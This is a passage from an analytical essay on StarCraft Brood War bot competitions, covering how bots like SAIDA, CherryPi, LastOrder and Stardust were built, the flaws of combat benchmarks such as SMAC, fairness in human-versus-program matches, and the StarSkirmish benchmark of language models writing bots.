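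Only ten teams registered for the 2013 AIIDE competition, and eight submitted a bot. Churchill blamed the low turnout mainly on the time it took to write a bot, and on the same few bots winning every year, which several prospective authors had told him was intimidating.

Lack of time still limits established bot authors. According to the project page *Steamhammer*, Scott had planned better Mutalisk control for AIIDE 2026, but it was "not even close to ready in time". Overmind had won with excellent Mutalisk control 16 years earlier, but its team never published the code it competed with, so others had to solve the problem again.

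Academic researchers instead had an incentive to publish new methods. In 2013 Churchill pointed out that he could hand-code rules for changing strategy during a game, such as expanding when the opponent defends. "But does this advance the state of AI?" he asked. Such rules might have helped a bot against people, but they would have given a researcher little to publish.

Some teams chose their methods mainly for research. ForceBot was written in GOAL, a language for programming software agents. StarcraftGP is a program that writes bots, and two of the bots it wrote were the first in international competitions that no person had written directly. At the start of each game, MegaBot chose one of three existing bots (Skynet, Xelnaga or NUSBot) to play it. These are reasonable experiments, but a team that only wanted a strong bot would probably have worked on something else.

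Churchill and Kelly reported in 2017 that most improvement came from better knowledge of the game, with bot authors watching matches and fixing obvious errors by hand. Researchers had little reason to spend years on this work. *The First MicroRTS Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Ontañón, Barriga and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in a much simpler RTS game, designed to focus on research problems instead of StarCraft's many engineering problems. That was sensible for research, but it left those engineering problems to hobbyists.

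### Descendants of a few bots

The rule that entrants publish their code was meant to save newcomers this work. Churchill told them in 2013 that they no longer needed to write a bot from scratch. He later put UAlbertaBot's openings and settings in a separate text file, so that an author could change its strategy without editing the program. By 2017 more than ten bots in the competitions were based on UAlbertaBot, according to Čertický and colleagues. The table lists some of the best-known bots built from published ones.

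| Bot | Based on | One of its results |
|---|---|---|
| Xelnaga | AIUR | Third at CIG 2011 |
| ICEBot | AIUR | First at AIIDE 2014 |
| LetaBot | UAlbertaBot | Third at AIIDE 2014 |
| Overkill | UAlbertaBot | Third at AIIDE 2015 |
| cpac | UAlbertaBot and Steamhammer | Fourth at AIIDE 2017 |
| Locutus | Steamhammer | First at AIIDE 2019 |

Authors who copied an existing bot started with working code for building, scouting and fighting, so they could spend their time on what they wanted to change. They also inherited the original author's way of dividing the game into sub-problems, along with any faults they did not notice. If several entrants share a fault, one counter can work against all of them, which raises a bot's score when results are averaged across opponents. This probably made exploiting common weaknesses more effective, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

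Strong bots also came from outside this family. One of them, tscmoo, won in 2015 and used no external libraries. Dimitrijevic's first bot, Stone, came 19th that year, near the bottom of the ranking. He rewrote it as Iron, which won in 2016. Beating the other bots evidently took far less work than beating professionals.

### Progress towards standard play

There is good evidence that bots' play did not become narrower over time. It should have if authors had only learned to exploit each other's bots. AIIDE and CIG kept some old bots in the field for comparison, and these did worse each year. ICEBot won 83 per cent of its games at CIG in 2014 but 54 per cent in 2015, with only slight changes for the new maps. The 2013 version of UAlbertaBot fell from 60 to 48 per cent. Čertický and colleagues report that many expert players who watched the games also thought bots were moving towards standard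 play, with plans for the middle and late game, whereas earlier bots had often had only a rush.

Rooijackers's account suggests how competition could cause this. In 2014 he made LetaBot exploit the weak early defence of almost every other bot. By the end of 2015, LetaBot finished only tenth at AIIDE with a similar attack. He then stopped exploiting other bots' faults and worked on a sound general style that could beat both bots and people. Successful rushes gave other programmers a reason to improve their bots' defence, and better defence gave rush-bot programmers a reason to learn the rest of the game. ZZZKBot's later victories show that this process was slow and incomplete.

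Those who blame incentives can reply that bots improved only in the ways that other bots forced them to. Čertický and colleagues found that most bots still chose a prepared plan at the start of a game and followed it to the end. Standard openings and better army composition win games against bots. Recognising a trick mid-game helps mainly against opponents that invent tricks, and few bots invented any.

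That reply explains why authors neglected adaptation, but not whether they would have succeeded if they had tried. The best-documented attempt to build a bot for playing against people is MJBOT, which beat the middle-level player but lost to the professional in 2017, after less than five months of work. Supporters of the effort explanation can say that five months was too short, but unless they say how much work would have been enough, no failed attempt could count against their explanation.

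## What better parts and more labour achieved

The three explanations imply different results from improving one module or adding labour. If bad connections between modules hold bots back, a better module should help only as far as the rest of the bot can use it. Supporters of whole-game learning would expect this too, and would expect hand-written bots to stall below professional level however much work goes into them. If bots fall short mainly because too little work has gone into them, enough work should bring them to professional level. Between 2012 and 2023, several teams changed one module or added a lot of labour, and a few measured the effect.

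### UAlbertaBot in 2012 and 2013

In 2012 UAlbertaBot gained a choice of three openings, and Churchill blamed this for its failure to finish second at AIIDE. The arithmetic supports his explanation. Each pair of bots played 184 games, and AIUR finished 3.6 percentage points ahead, or about seven wins per opponent. If the Zealot rush beat an opponent 80 per cent of the time and the two poorly written openings never did, UCB1 would still have tried each of those two about nine times in 184 games, losing UAlbertaBot about 15 wins.

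At CIG that year, Churchill left out UAlbertaBot's learning and had it rush in every game. It finished ahead of AIUR, winning 65.2 per cent of its games to AIUR's 60.4. The comparison is flawed because CIG used maps that suited UAlbertaBot's scouting, and the competition's faulty file folders hampered AIUR's learning.

It is less clear how much the combat simulator, SparCraft, helped. Churchill and colleagues call it the major addition of 2013, but Churchill dates it to 2012 in his history of the competitions. The earlier date is more likely, because he writes in his report on the 2013 event that the bot at CIG 2013 already had the simulator, and in his history that the bot he sent there was the 2012 version.

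If so, the simulator alone cannot explain the victory at AIIDE 2013, because a bot that already had it came third at AIIDE 2012 and finished 24 percentage points behind Skynet at CIG 2013. A few weeks after CIG, the revised bot won AIIDE with 1,154 wins in 1,400 games. Churchill's official report gives its win rate as 82.43 per cent, while Churchill and colleagues give 84.49 per cent.

The revision gave the simulator sole control over when the bot advanced or retreated. But Churchill also sped up the opening, so that Zealots reached the enemy about 15 seconds earlier. He improved how new workers spread out over the minerals, which saved up to 10 seconds. The new rule on chasing scouts, the special attack on Skynet and a more favourable field helped too.

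This could support the view that connections matter, since the simulator seems to have become more valuable once the rest of the bot suited it. But most of the changes were ordinary repairs, which fits the effort explanation equally well. Running the 2013 bot without the simulator would have shown how much the simulator contributed, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

### LastOrder's learned macromanagement

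The Bilibili team behind LastOrder thought hand-written rules for macromanagement were a key reason bots trailed professionals. In *Macro Action Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft*, Xu, Kuang and colleagues (2018) describe how they replaced those rules with a neural network but kept hand-written code to carry out its decisions. The network chose among 54 orders, such as producing Zerglings or sending Mutalisks to harass the enemy's second base.

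Because wins alone gave the network little to learn from, Xu and colleagues based the reward on the score that StarCraft calculates for each player's units, buildings and resources:

reward = γ^t × (own score − enemy score) / max(own score, enemy score)

Here t is the length of the game and γ is a discount that shrinks the reward as the game gets longer. Losing with 4,000 points to the opponent's 5,000 gives −0.2 before the discount, and losing with 1,000 to 5,000 gives −0.8, so the network could learn that some defeats were better than others.

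In a trial on one map, LastOrder trained against six bots for 24 hours on 1,000 machines and by the end won almost every game. Against Ximp, the Carrier bot, LastOrder learned to expand quickly while its opponent stayed in its base, and then to build Scourge, cheap flyers that blow themselves up against larger ones. When the researchers rewarded only wins and losses, LastOrder never learned to beat Ximp.

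After training against all 28 entrants from AIIDE 2017, LastOrder won 83 per cent of about 8,500 games against them. ZZZKBot, the 2017 champion, won less than 2 per cent of its games against LastOrder, so the network had learned to stop rushes that many bot authors had failed to stop with hand-written rules. But LastOrder lost 99 per cent of its games against Iron and 97 per cent against PurpleWave. It won 89 per cent against the other 26 bots.

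Xu and colleagues partly explain LastOrder's defeats by Iron. Iron blocked a choke point with a building, and LastOrder's hand-written code did not recognise that the way was closed, so the bot usually lost a large part of its army there. A better choice of what to build could not fix this.

The same version of LastOrder came 11th of 25 at AIIDE 2018. Xu and colleagues give two reasons. Six opponents, including SAIDA, CherryPi and Locutus, controlled their units so much better that good macromanagement was not enough. LastOrder also did badly against two new Terran bots, probably because only four of its 28 training opponents were Terran. It won about 75 per cent against the remaining new bots, which the researchers consider close to their earlier result. But leaving out the eight opponents that gave LastOrder the most trouble was bound to raise its average, so this is weak evidence that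 its performance held up.

LastOrder's 83 per cent also came from an easier test than the tournament. The bot had trained against every opponent in the test, and the researchers had switched off the opponents' learning between games. Even so, the result is evidence against a strong version of the integration view, because one learned module made an otherwise ordinary bot competitive. Its losses to Iron and the 2018 leaders suggest that the weaker modules then limited how well it played.

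### CherryPi's learned modules

Facebook's CherryPi came sixth at AIIDE 2017, winning 2,049 of 2,966 games, according to Digital Trends' *Facebook's CherryPi suffered defeat in 'StarCraft'*. It came second a year later. By then it had a learned module for choosing strategies, but Dan Gant, who wrote PurpleWave, had also joined the team, so either could explain the better placing. Facebook AI Research's *Hello, Github!* (2018) describes the bot's modular framework, which made it possible to change one part at a time and count the wins.

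Gehring, Ju and colleagues (2018), in *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft*, tested the new module, which can change the bot's plan during a game. CherryPi had 25 hand-written build orders, each of which also set when to expand and attack. Every five seconds a network estimated the chance of winning with each build order, and the bot switched if another's estimate was at least one percentage point higher. They first trained the network on 2.8 million games in which the bot had switched at random. They then compared the bot using the trained network with the same bot playing one build order throughout.

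| Opponents | Without switching | With switching |
|---|---|---|
| Bots used in training | 79 per cent | 88 to 89 per cent |
| A newer version of Locutus | 39 per cent | 58 to 64 per cent |
| A newer version of McRave | 56 per cent | 69 to 73 per cent |

The ranges cover four variants of the network. Two of them also learned to predict the opponent's hidden units, which made no clear difference to the win rate.

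These are large gains for one module and support the view that bots lacked strategy more than they lacked better connections. The other modules were unchanged and evidently could carry out a change of plan mid-game. However, the benefit in a tournament would probably be smaller. Gehring and colleagues started games with every available build order in turn, including poor ones, and the network could help the bot recover from a bad start. A bot that has already learned its best opening against an opponent has less to gain. The researchers also considered other versions of Locutus and McRave for training, so these two opponents were not entirely new.

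The module's strength depended on which opponents it practised against. At first CherryPi beat SAIDA, the 2018 winner, in only 17 per cent of games. After the tournament the team added one opening and retrained the network against the newly published bots. As Gehring (2018) reports in *Build Order Switch Retraining Has Arrived*, CherryPi then won about 55 to 60 per cent of games against a slightly later version of SAIDA. Because the team made both changes together, it is unclear how much the retraining contributed.

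A second Facebook experiment is the best available evidence on how modules interact. In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained a network on human games to estimate which units the fog of war was hiding. In separate accuracy tests, it located hidden units better than the usual method of remembering where each unit was last seen. They then gave the network's estimates to a rule-based Zerg bot, whose rules they left unchanged. Some versions used the estimates for production, some for tactics (where to place the army and when to fight), and some for both. Other versions cheated by using the true numbers instead.

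The unmodified bot won 61 per cent of its games. The table shows the other versions' win rates, in per cent, over 1,820 games each.

| Information about hidden units | Tactics only | Production only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True numbers | 57 | 66 | 72 |
| Estimate for the present | 57 | 62 | 59 |
| Estimate for 5 seconds ahead | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| Estimate for 30 seconds ahead | 50 | 59 | 49 |

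The estimates helped production by up to five points but never helped tactics. Synnaeve and colleagues attribute this to fluctuating errors. If the network estimates too few enemy tanks now and too many a few seconds later, the production module still ends up with about the right army. The same errors make the tactics module send the army forward and then pull it back, losing units without gaining anything.

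Perfect information made the bot four points worse when only tactics used it and five points better when only production did. When both used it, the bot gained eleven points, rather than the one point expected from adding the two effects. With so many games, chance is an unlikely explanation. The joint gain also exceeded the sum of the separate gains in a subset of games against four Terran bots, where the separate gains were two and five points and the joint gain was again eleven.

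So the value of a better part depended on what another part was doing. The integration view predicts this, and it would be hard to explain if bots only needed good modules. The cause is less certain. The researchers had tuned the tactics rules for a bot with limited sight, so the rules may have been too cautious or too bold once the bot could see everything. They also placed each hidden unit at the centre of its map square, which could mislead an army more than a production planner. They suggest that adjusting the rules might help, in which case the remaining problem would be one of labour.

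### Exchanging modules between bots

Researchers could extend Facebook's experiment from information to modules by swapping modules between bots in a controlled test. Suppose bots A and B win 70 and 50 per cent of games against the same opponents, and researchers swap their combat modules. If the mixed bots win 65 and 55 per cent, each module contributes about as much in either bot, and an author could build a strong bot by combining the best modules. If the mixed bots win only 45 and 40 per cent, each bot's original modules depend on being used together.

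The next step would be to measure how much work the mixed bots need to recover their lost wins. The researchers could give a programmer a fixed number of hours to adjust the bots and then repeat the games. If a week of adjustment recovered the wins, poor connections between modules would be a real fault but quick to repair. If months of work did not, the division into modules would be a plausible cause. To test whole-game learning, they would also need to train the same modules together and separately, with equal data and computing power.

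About 1,800 games for each of four bots would be enough to distinguish a difference of five percentage points from chance, and the AIIDE machines of 2013 could have played these games in about a week. Getting modules from different bots to work together would be harder than running the games, because each bot's author decides what information its modules exchange. The descendants of UAlbertaBot would be a good place to start, since many of them still share its structure.

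### SAIDA

SAIDA is the clearest case of paid labour on a mostly hand-written bot. Samsung SDS held an internal StarCraft programming contest in 2017, and some of the developers who did well proposed building a world champion. The company agreed, and eight of them began in January 2018. According to their project page, TeamSAIDA, they started from UAlbertaBot, completely restructured it, and aimed to build the first StarCraft AI to defeat a professional.

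If all eight developers worked on SAIDA full time until the tournament began at the end of October, it took over six person-years, far more than most hobbyists could spend. The bot scouted throughout the game, changed its strategy to suit the opponent, and used what it had learned to time its attacks. Samsung SDS announced that it won 2,484 games and lost 106, a win rate of 96 per cent.

Headlines overstated the contrast between SAIDA and the bots that used machine learning. MIT Technology Review reports that the developers coded SAIDA's responses by hand because their reinforcement learning was not ready in time, while the second- and third-placed teams used more modern learning methods. But Samsung SDS says that it applied machine learning to 110,000 professional replays, and a learned model appears to have helped decide when SAIDA attacked. The third-placed team built its bot in six weeks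 by adapting existing code, so labour alone did not determine the ranking.

SAIDA's victory supports the effort explanation for games between bots. A few good programmers, working for less than a year with a design that critics thought outdated, produced a bot that nearly always beat the others. CherryPi's improvement a few weeks later shows that much of that lead depended on surprise. SAIDA's developers do not seem to have published a match against a professional player, and Samsung withdrew the bot the following year. Churchill thought at the time that bots, including SAIDA, were still nowhere near the experts.

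### Stardust

Bruce Nielsen wrote Stardust, the most successful hand-written bot of the early 2020s, alone in his spare time. He had built his earlier bot, Locutus, on someone else's code to find out whether he liked the work. He started Stardust from scratch shortly after AIIDE 2018, hoping to finish it for the 2019 season, but he had less time than expected and needed another year. He explains the new design in the comments on Scott's *new bot Stardust* (2020).

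The most visible change was in how armies moved. Stardust borrows from flocking models, in which each member of a group adjusts its movement to its neighbours, so its units advance and retreat together. Scott, who watched its games, noticed that the army kept a constant distance from the enemy's front line. When a fight began, nearly all its units could fire at once, whereas Locutus's army moved back and forth in a jumble.

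Nielsen also replaced fixed build orders. Stardust's strategy module lists the units it wants in order of priority, and its production module works out what to build and when. The bot repeats this calculation on every frame, so a new strategy immediately affects every purchase. For example, if a scout detects an early attack, the strategy module can move Zealots to the top of the list, and the next minerals go to them instead of a new base. The plans are sometimes slightly less efficient than a carefully tuned opening, which would briefly delay a worker to get the first Zealot sooner.

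Stardust therefore connects strategy and production in a way that bots with fixed scripts did not. Nielsen thought its strong reactions had already made it better than Locutus, which relied more on learning a good opening from earlier games. At AIIDE 2020 Stardust saved no information between games, and Scott's *AIIDE 2020* attributes its success to "great execution".

It won that tournament, and *Competition Result* (2020) lists it first at CoG that year, ahead of PurpleWave and BananaBrain. At AIIDE 2021, it won 95.63 per cent of its games, including at least 126 of 150 against each opponent. It then came second to BananaBrain in 2022 and 2023. In *SSCAIT 2022 prospects*, Scott expected it to compete with BananaBrain and krasi0 for first place in the student tournament.

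This record is evidence that a hand-written bot could lead the field through better integrated modules, but it does not prove that integration was decisive, because Nielsen changed the movement, the production and most of the remaining code together. By his own account, the first version was "quite primitive" in its strategies and choice of units, and did not yet account for bunkers or weapons that damage several units at once. A bot with such gaps could evidently dominate other bots, which supports the argument that competitions demanded too little. According to the bot's project page, *Stardust*, Nielsen has mostly optimised it for tournaments between AI programs.

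Stardust and SAIDA never met at AIIDE, and their similar win rates came against different opponents, so it is unclear whether spare-time work on Stardust achieved more than Samsung's team did with SAIDA.

Nielsen's attempts to hide Stardust also show why results between bots are hard to interpret. He believed that SAIDA and CherryPi had done better against Locutus in 2018 because their teams could train against a recent version. He also thought he had missed the top three because CSE, a bot based on Locutus, used an opening that countered Locutus's reactions. In 2020 he therefore encrypted Stardust inside the version that others could download, so it played as Locutus on their computers. Rivals could watch Stardust's games but could not train against it before the AIIDE deadline.

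### A series against people of known rating

More labour clearly made hand-written bots better at beating other bots. Only games against people of known rank could show whether it also brought them closer to professional level. People can play Stardust on SCHNAIL, a platform for games against bots, but casual games there would be weak evidence of its level without the players' ratings.

A useful series would include an older bot for comparison. SAIDA and UAlbertaBot are a natural pair, because one grew out of the other and the amount of work between them is roughly known. Each would play the same amateurs, strong amateurs and professionals under the same limits on speed. The organisers could then estimate a rating for each bot from its results, using the formula that chess and many online ladders rely on:

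expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − bot's rating) / 400))

A bot rated 200 points below its opponent should score about 24 per cent. After 100 games against evenly matched opponents, a bot's estimated rating would be accurate to within about 70 points.

Each person should also play the same bot many times, because people have often beaten bots by finding a habit and exploiting it. If SAIDA scored 50 per cent in first games against strong amateurs but only 10 per cent by the tenth, Samsung's labour would have produced better standard play without the ability to notice that an opponent has found a weakness. If SAIDA kept its score through ten games while UAlbertaBot's fell sharply, more labour would have improved that ability, which bots most lacked against Bakuryu and Djem5.

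Such a series would make it possible to test the effort explanation. Its supporters could predict how many rating points a given amount of work should add, and then test a later version of the same bot. If the rating against people rose steadily with the hours spent, lack of labour would be a good explanation of the gap. If a bot kept rising in the tournament rankings but not in its rating against people, its author might have been working on the wrong things, so the organisers would also need to test a team that worked only on beating people. If that team's bot had not improved against people after several years, that would be strong evidence against the effort explanation.

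## What StarCraft contests show about game benchmarks

SAIDA's rank among bots is a poor predictor of how it would do in a series against human players, and a score on one part of the game would be no better.

A score on a sub-problem shows how well a program reaches a goal it was given. Churchill and Buro's combat search, for example, could score well by winning battles that were not worth fighting. A rank among bots shows how often a bot beats the other entrants, so it depends on which bots enter. ZZZKBot's rush beat most bots at CIG 2015, but In-Suk Oh stopped it easily. A result against people is the most direct evidence of human-level play, but it applies only to those players, match conditions and number of games.

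*Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) makes a similar distinction between benchmarks, which are sets of test cases for different abilities, and milestones, which are narrow, difficult targets such as beating a champion. Because a competition has to name a winner, its organisers must choose a winning criterion, which favours some approaches and tempts entrants to fit their programs to it.

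### Combat as a separate benchmark

Research groups used to test bots on parts of Brood War in their own ways, which made their results hard to compare. In *A Benchmark for StarCraft Intelligent Agents*, Uriarte and Ontañón proposed a common set of scenarios and ways to measure performance on them. According to StarCraft AI, a website that collects such problems, each scenario starts from a prepared situation, and the bot must defeat its opponent or survive as long as possible.

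The most widely used test of this kind, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), or SMAC, is based on StarCraft II but contains only combat. A program cannot gather minerals, construct buildings or choose its army. An ordinary bot controls all its units centrally, but in SMAC each unit is a separate agent that sees only its own surroundings. It can move, stop or attack a particular enemy. The game's built-in AI controls the other side.

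SMAC's designers wanted to test cooperation among learning programs, and unit control suited that purpose. They point out that human players also practise unit control separately. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the scenarios have up to 27 agents and that many mix several types of unit. The scenarios range from easy to "super hard". In one of the hard ones, five Marines fight six.

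Within a few years, the best algorithms had reached near-perfect scores on the benchmark, according to *SMACv2* (2022), which introduced a successor. A later paper, *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* (2025), lists two super-hard scenarios as still unsolved by five leading methods. In one of them, three Stalkers (Protoss ranged units) and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots. The two papers can both be correct, because an algorithm can have a very high average and still fail on a couple of maps. But the benchmark can then distinguish the best algorithms only by their results on those few maps.

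### Winning without watching the battle

SMAC had a worse problem than high scores. It was supposed to require units to cooperate while each saw only part of the battle, but *SMACv2* showed that policies (the rules programs use to choose actions) could win a substantial share of battles in many scenarios with almost no information about the fight. The policies were trained to act on how much time had passed, without receiving the enemies' positions or which units were still alive.

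They could do so because SMAC's battles varied so little. If five Marines always start in the same places and the enemy always walks straight at them, a program can learn a fixed list of orders, such as stepping back twice, firing at enemy number three for four seconds, and then firing at enemy number one. The list works as long as the fight goes the same way. If the enemy came from the other side, the Marines would step towards it and fire at nothing.

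A high score in those scenarios was therefore poor evidence that the units had learned to react to the enemy or to each other. The almost blind policies failed in other scenarios. Nobody could tell from the win rate alone which scenarios required observation, so the researchers had to take the information away and see whether the score fell.

SMACv2 makes memorised orders much less useful. It varies the units on each side and their starting positions from one battle to the next, so an algorithm has to do well in battles it has not seen during training. It also gives each type of unit its real sight and attack ranges, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all.

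### Changing the opponent

SMACv2 varied the battles, but the enemy was still the built-in AI. A program can learn the habits of a single opponent just as it can learn a single starting position. According to *HLSMAC* (2025), another successor to SMAC, SMAC-Hard, set out to correct this in 2024, because algorithms had been exploiting particular weaknesses of an unchanging enemy instead of learning strategies that would work against others.

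SMAC-Hard lets researchers write several enemy strategies and have the game pick among them at random. It also lets learning programs play both sides, according to *MARPO* (2025). *SLICR* (2026) goes further by training enemy teams and freezing them to form a population of opponents. It tests algorithms on strategies they did not face in training, which Xu and colleagues' first test of LastOrder did not do.

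*StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the built-in AI with other learning algorithms. The algorithms fight each other in pairs or face a mixture drawn from several algorithms. This removes the fixed enemy whose habits everyone can learn, but scores again depend on which algorithms take part, as they did in the bot tournaments.

Most of these changes make combat tests harder, but the tests still don't cover the full game. *HLSMAC* is a partial exception because it is meant to test high-level strategy. Even a perfect score on SMAC-Hard would not show that a program could choose when to fight, gather the resources to build an army or find the enemy's second base.

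### Fairness between people and programs

Matches against people avoid the problem of artificial goals, but the two sides may not be playing the same game. Canaan and colleagues distinguish seven ways such a match can be unfair. The StarCraft examples in the table come from the bots and matches described earlier.

| Dimension | What has to be equal | StarCraft example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The information each side receives, and its form | BWAPI supplies exact figures for everything visible, while a person sees one screen |
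| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | Tscmoo reached 19,000 actions a minute |
| Experience | Time spent playing, and under what conditions | AlphaStar's programs each played 16,000 games at a time |
| Knowledge | Access to what others have worked out | Bots start with prepared build orders, and AlphaStar learned from 971,000 replays |
| Computing power | Resources for training and play | AlphaStar's league used 384 specialised chips |
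| Psychology | Exposure to fatigue, fear and other feelings | Only the human player can become tired or nervous |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the world outside the game | A person already knows what a wall or a decoy is for |

In human sport, rules usually cover the first two dimensions, such as through weight classes or bans on certain equipment. The others count as part of a player's skill. People admire a chess player who has studied more openings, but may call the same advantage unfair in a machine. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair match would require a machine that was essentially a human being who had lived a human life.

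Unequal matches can still be informative, depending mostly on which side had the advantage and which side won. Song's bot opponents had the better interface, which makes his victories more convincing. AlphaStar's ten wins in December 2018 are harder to interpret because the program had the better view of the map. DeepMind's later limits on its camera and actions removed much of that doubt but did not equalise experience or computing power.

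Insisting on equal conditions for bots and humans in every detail would not help either. Canaan and colleagues argue that if bots had to recognise every unit from the pixels on the screen, progress in game AI would have to wait for progress in computer vision. They also defend programs that are fast and have a lot of information, because nobody would want to slow down a useful system outside a game.

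A single exhibition may also have too few games to expose a program's weaknesses. In April 2019 OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, beat the world champions. OpenAI then let the public play it for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of its competitive games, but one team found a way to beat it ten times in a row. StarCraft players had similarly found ways to beat bots after learning their habits in a game or two. A high win rate against thousands of strangers therefore doesn't show that a program can withstand one persistent opponent.

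### What a report should contain

Volz and Naujoks want researchers to report enough detail for others to interpret a result. Their guidelines cover the problem, the program and the way of measuring performance.

A benchmark report should define the problem by stating the task, the information the program receives, the actions it can take, and any time limits. Changing one of these can change what the test measures. Volz and Naujoks use chess as an example. If fog hid some of the pieces, the player would still have to choose a legal move, but searching through known positions would no longer be enough.

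They ask for details of the computing resources the program used in training and in play, and of the human knowledge built into it. Both would matter in comparing AlphaStar with TStarBot1, which relied on hand-written actions.

They distinguish relative results from absolute ones. A relative result, such as UAlbertaBot's lead over Skynet at AIIDE 2013, depends on the other entrants. An absolute result might be the win rate against a fixed set of opponents. They recommend absolute measures for benchmarks, so that someone can test a new program later without replaying the other programs' games.

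They also think that a benchmark should never be the only test of a method. If journals accepted only papers that raised a particular score, researchers would produce small modifications to raise it. They warn, too, that a larger version of a task may be a different challenge. A program can play Connect Four perfectly on a small board by examining every continuation, but on a big enough board this takes too much computing power.

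Still, Volz and Naujoks defend small tests because large programs usually consist of several components, and it helps to know what each can do. The Brood War bots are better evidence that large programs have several components than that testing each one helps. Tests did identify good combat and production modules, but an author could not tell from a module's score alone how much it would add to a complete bot.

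### StarSkirmish

In 2026 Kai McPheeters created StarSkirmish, which tests large language models by having them write complete Brood War bots. LLM Skirmish (2026), published that February, had already let models write code for a strategy game and revise it over five rounds, but they played only against each other. StarSkirmish also includes bots written by people, so its results have some connection to the older competitions.

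In *StarSkirmish Bench* version 0.1 (McPheeters, 26 September 2026), each model had one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++. It could compile the bot, play practice games and read a summary of each game, including construction times and fights. When the hour ended, the software collected whatever code was there. Ten models did this five times each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 practically tied for first, and only GPT-6 Sol came close to them.

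*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), published on 15 October, tested nine models, again with five runs each. This time every model worked inside its own company's coding program, at the highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra came first, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol, which cost little more than a tenth as much per run. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 were practically tied behind them, scoring between 37 and 39 out of 100.

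Those scores may make the models look closer to the human-written bots than they are. A score is the bot's win rate against 13 opponents, three of which are simple demonstration bots whose source code the models could read. A bot that beat those three every time and lost all its other games would score 23. If a model scored 38 and always beat the demonstration bots, it won only about 19 per cent of its games against the other ten.

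Even GPT-6 Astra's five bots won only about 19 of their 270 games (7 per cent) against the strongest opponents, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Luck could move that figure by about three percentage points either way, which is too little to change the conclusion that in October 2026, a leading model with an hour to work could not write a bot that came close to the best ones.

The 7 per cent measures what a model can do in an hour. It is much weaker evidence of what the same model could do in a month, or with an experienced bot author directing it. Nielsen spent well over a year of spare time on Stardust before its first tournament, and McPheeters says that the best models now benefit from more than an hour and plans longer versions.

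In version 0.2, the models received a skeleton bot that could mine and libraries for simulating combat and analysing maps, so they did not have to solve every sub-problem themselves. They still had to build an economy, choose an army, decide when to fight and make all of this work together. Their defeats fit the view that good parts are not enough for good play, but the time limit is an equally good explanation. Comparing runs of one, ten and a hundred hours would help to separate the two explanations.

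### From Elo ratings to a fixed set of opponents

Version 0.1 used a tournament. All 50 model-written bots, nine competitive human-written ones and the three demonstration bots played each other six times, twice on each of three maps. McPheeters then fitted an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, to each bot. From a model's average rating R, he calculated the share of games it should win against the 12 bots that people had written, G(R), and put this on a scale:

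Score = 100 × (G(R) − G(weakest demonstration bot)) / (G(Stardust) − G(weakest demonstration bot))

Suppose the weakest demonstration bot's expected share is 0.1, Stardust's is 0.9 and the model's is 0.4. The model scores 100 × (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 37.5.

This score was expressed in terms of human-written bots, but 49 of each model-written bot's 61 opponents were also written by models. If a model wrote a rush that most of those 49 could not stop, its rating rose. The formula would then predict more wins against human-written bots too, even if those bots stopped the rush every time. Elo assumes that strength against one opponent carries over to the next. That assumption can fail badly in StarCraft, as AIIDE had shown when bots beat each other in circles.

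In version 0.2, each model-written bot plays 18 games against every bot on the fixed list, 234 games in total, and no longer plays other model-written bots. Its score is the share of games it wins, which is the kind of absolute measure that Volz and Naujoks recommend. McPheeters can now add a new model without replaying the others' games, and scores from different years should be comparable.

But a fixed list is also easier to prepare for. The models could practise against all 13 opponents during the hour, so they faced no unfamiliar bots in the test. McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against the seven strongest bots on the list. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing them early, while their own bots were still losing. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception. It scored 37 after practising almost entirely against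 weaker bots.

This may mean that better models choose better practice, or that practicing against the test opponents raises the score directly, and probably both are true. Hiding two or three opponents until the final games, as SLICR does with enemy strategies, would measure how much of a model's skill carries over to bots it has not played.

Scores from the two versions are not comparable because, between September and October, McPheeters changed the scoring, the software around the models, the reasoning setting, and some of the models and opponents.

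### Spread and correlations

The same model can write a good bot in one run and a poor one in the next. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst runs were 18 points apart, compared with 9 for GPT-6 Astra and 8 for Claude Opus 5.5. Each bot plays only 234 games, so even if a model's five bots were equally strong, luck alone would put the best and worst about five to seven points apart, under plausible assumptions about the win rates. The gaps for Astra and Opus are only a little larger than that, but Argon's runs did differ in quality.

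Small differences between models therefore mean very little. An average of five runs as uneven as Argon's could easily be off by several points, so McPheeters is right to treat scores of 37 to 39 as a tie.

He also compared StarSkirmish with other tests using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. In September StarSkirmish correlated strongly with four public coding benchmarks. By October its correlation with one of these, Terminal-Bench, had weakened, and its correlation with a widely reported general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis was only 0.26. Its rankings were still similar to those from a set of olympiad programming problems and from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

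McPheeters suggests that companies tune their models for the best-known benchmarks, so scores on those benchmarks are less useful for predicting how the models do on other difficult work. That is plausible, but nine models are too few to establish it. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.26 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relation to a strong positive one. The change since September could also come from the new list of models or from running them in different software.

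### One race and three maps

All StarSkirmish games are Protoss against Protoss, on Heartbreak Ridge, Benzene and Destination. A model-written bot therefore never needs to recognise a Zergling rush or deal with Terran tanks, and it can ignore most of the game's units. All three maps have two starting positions, so a bot knows where the enemy is from the start. McPheeters notes that real bot tournaments are significantly harder.

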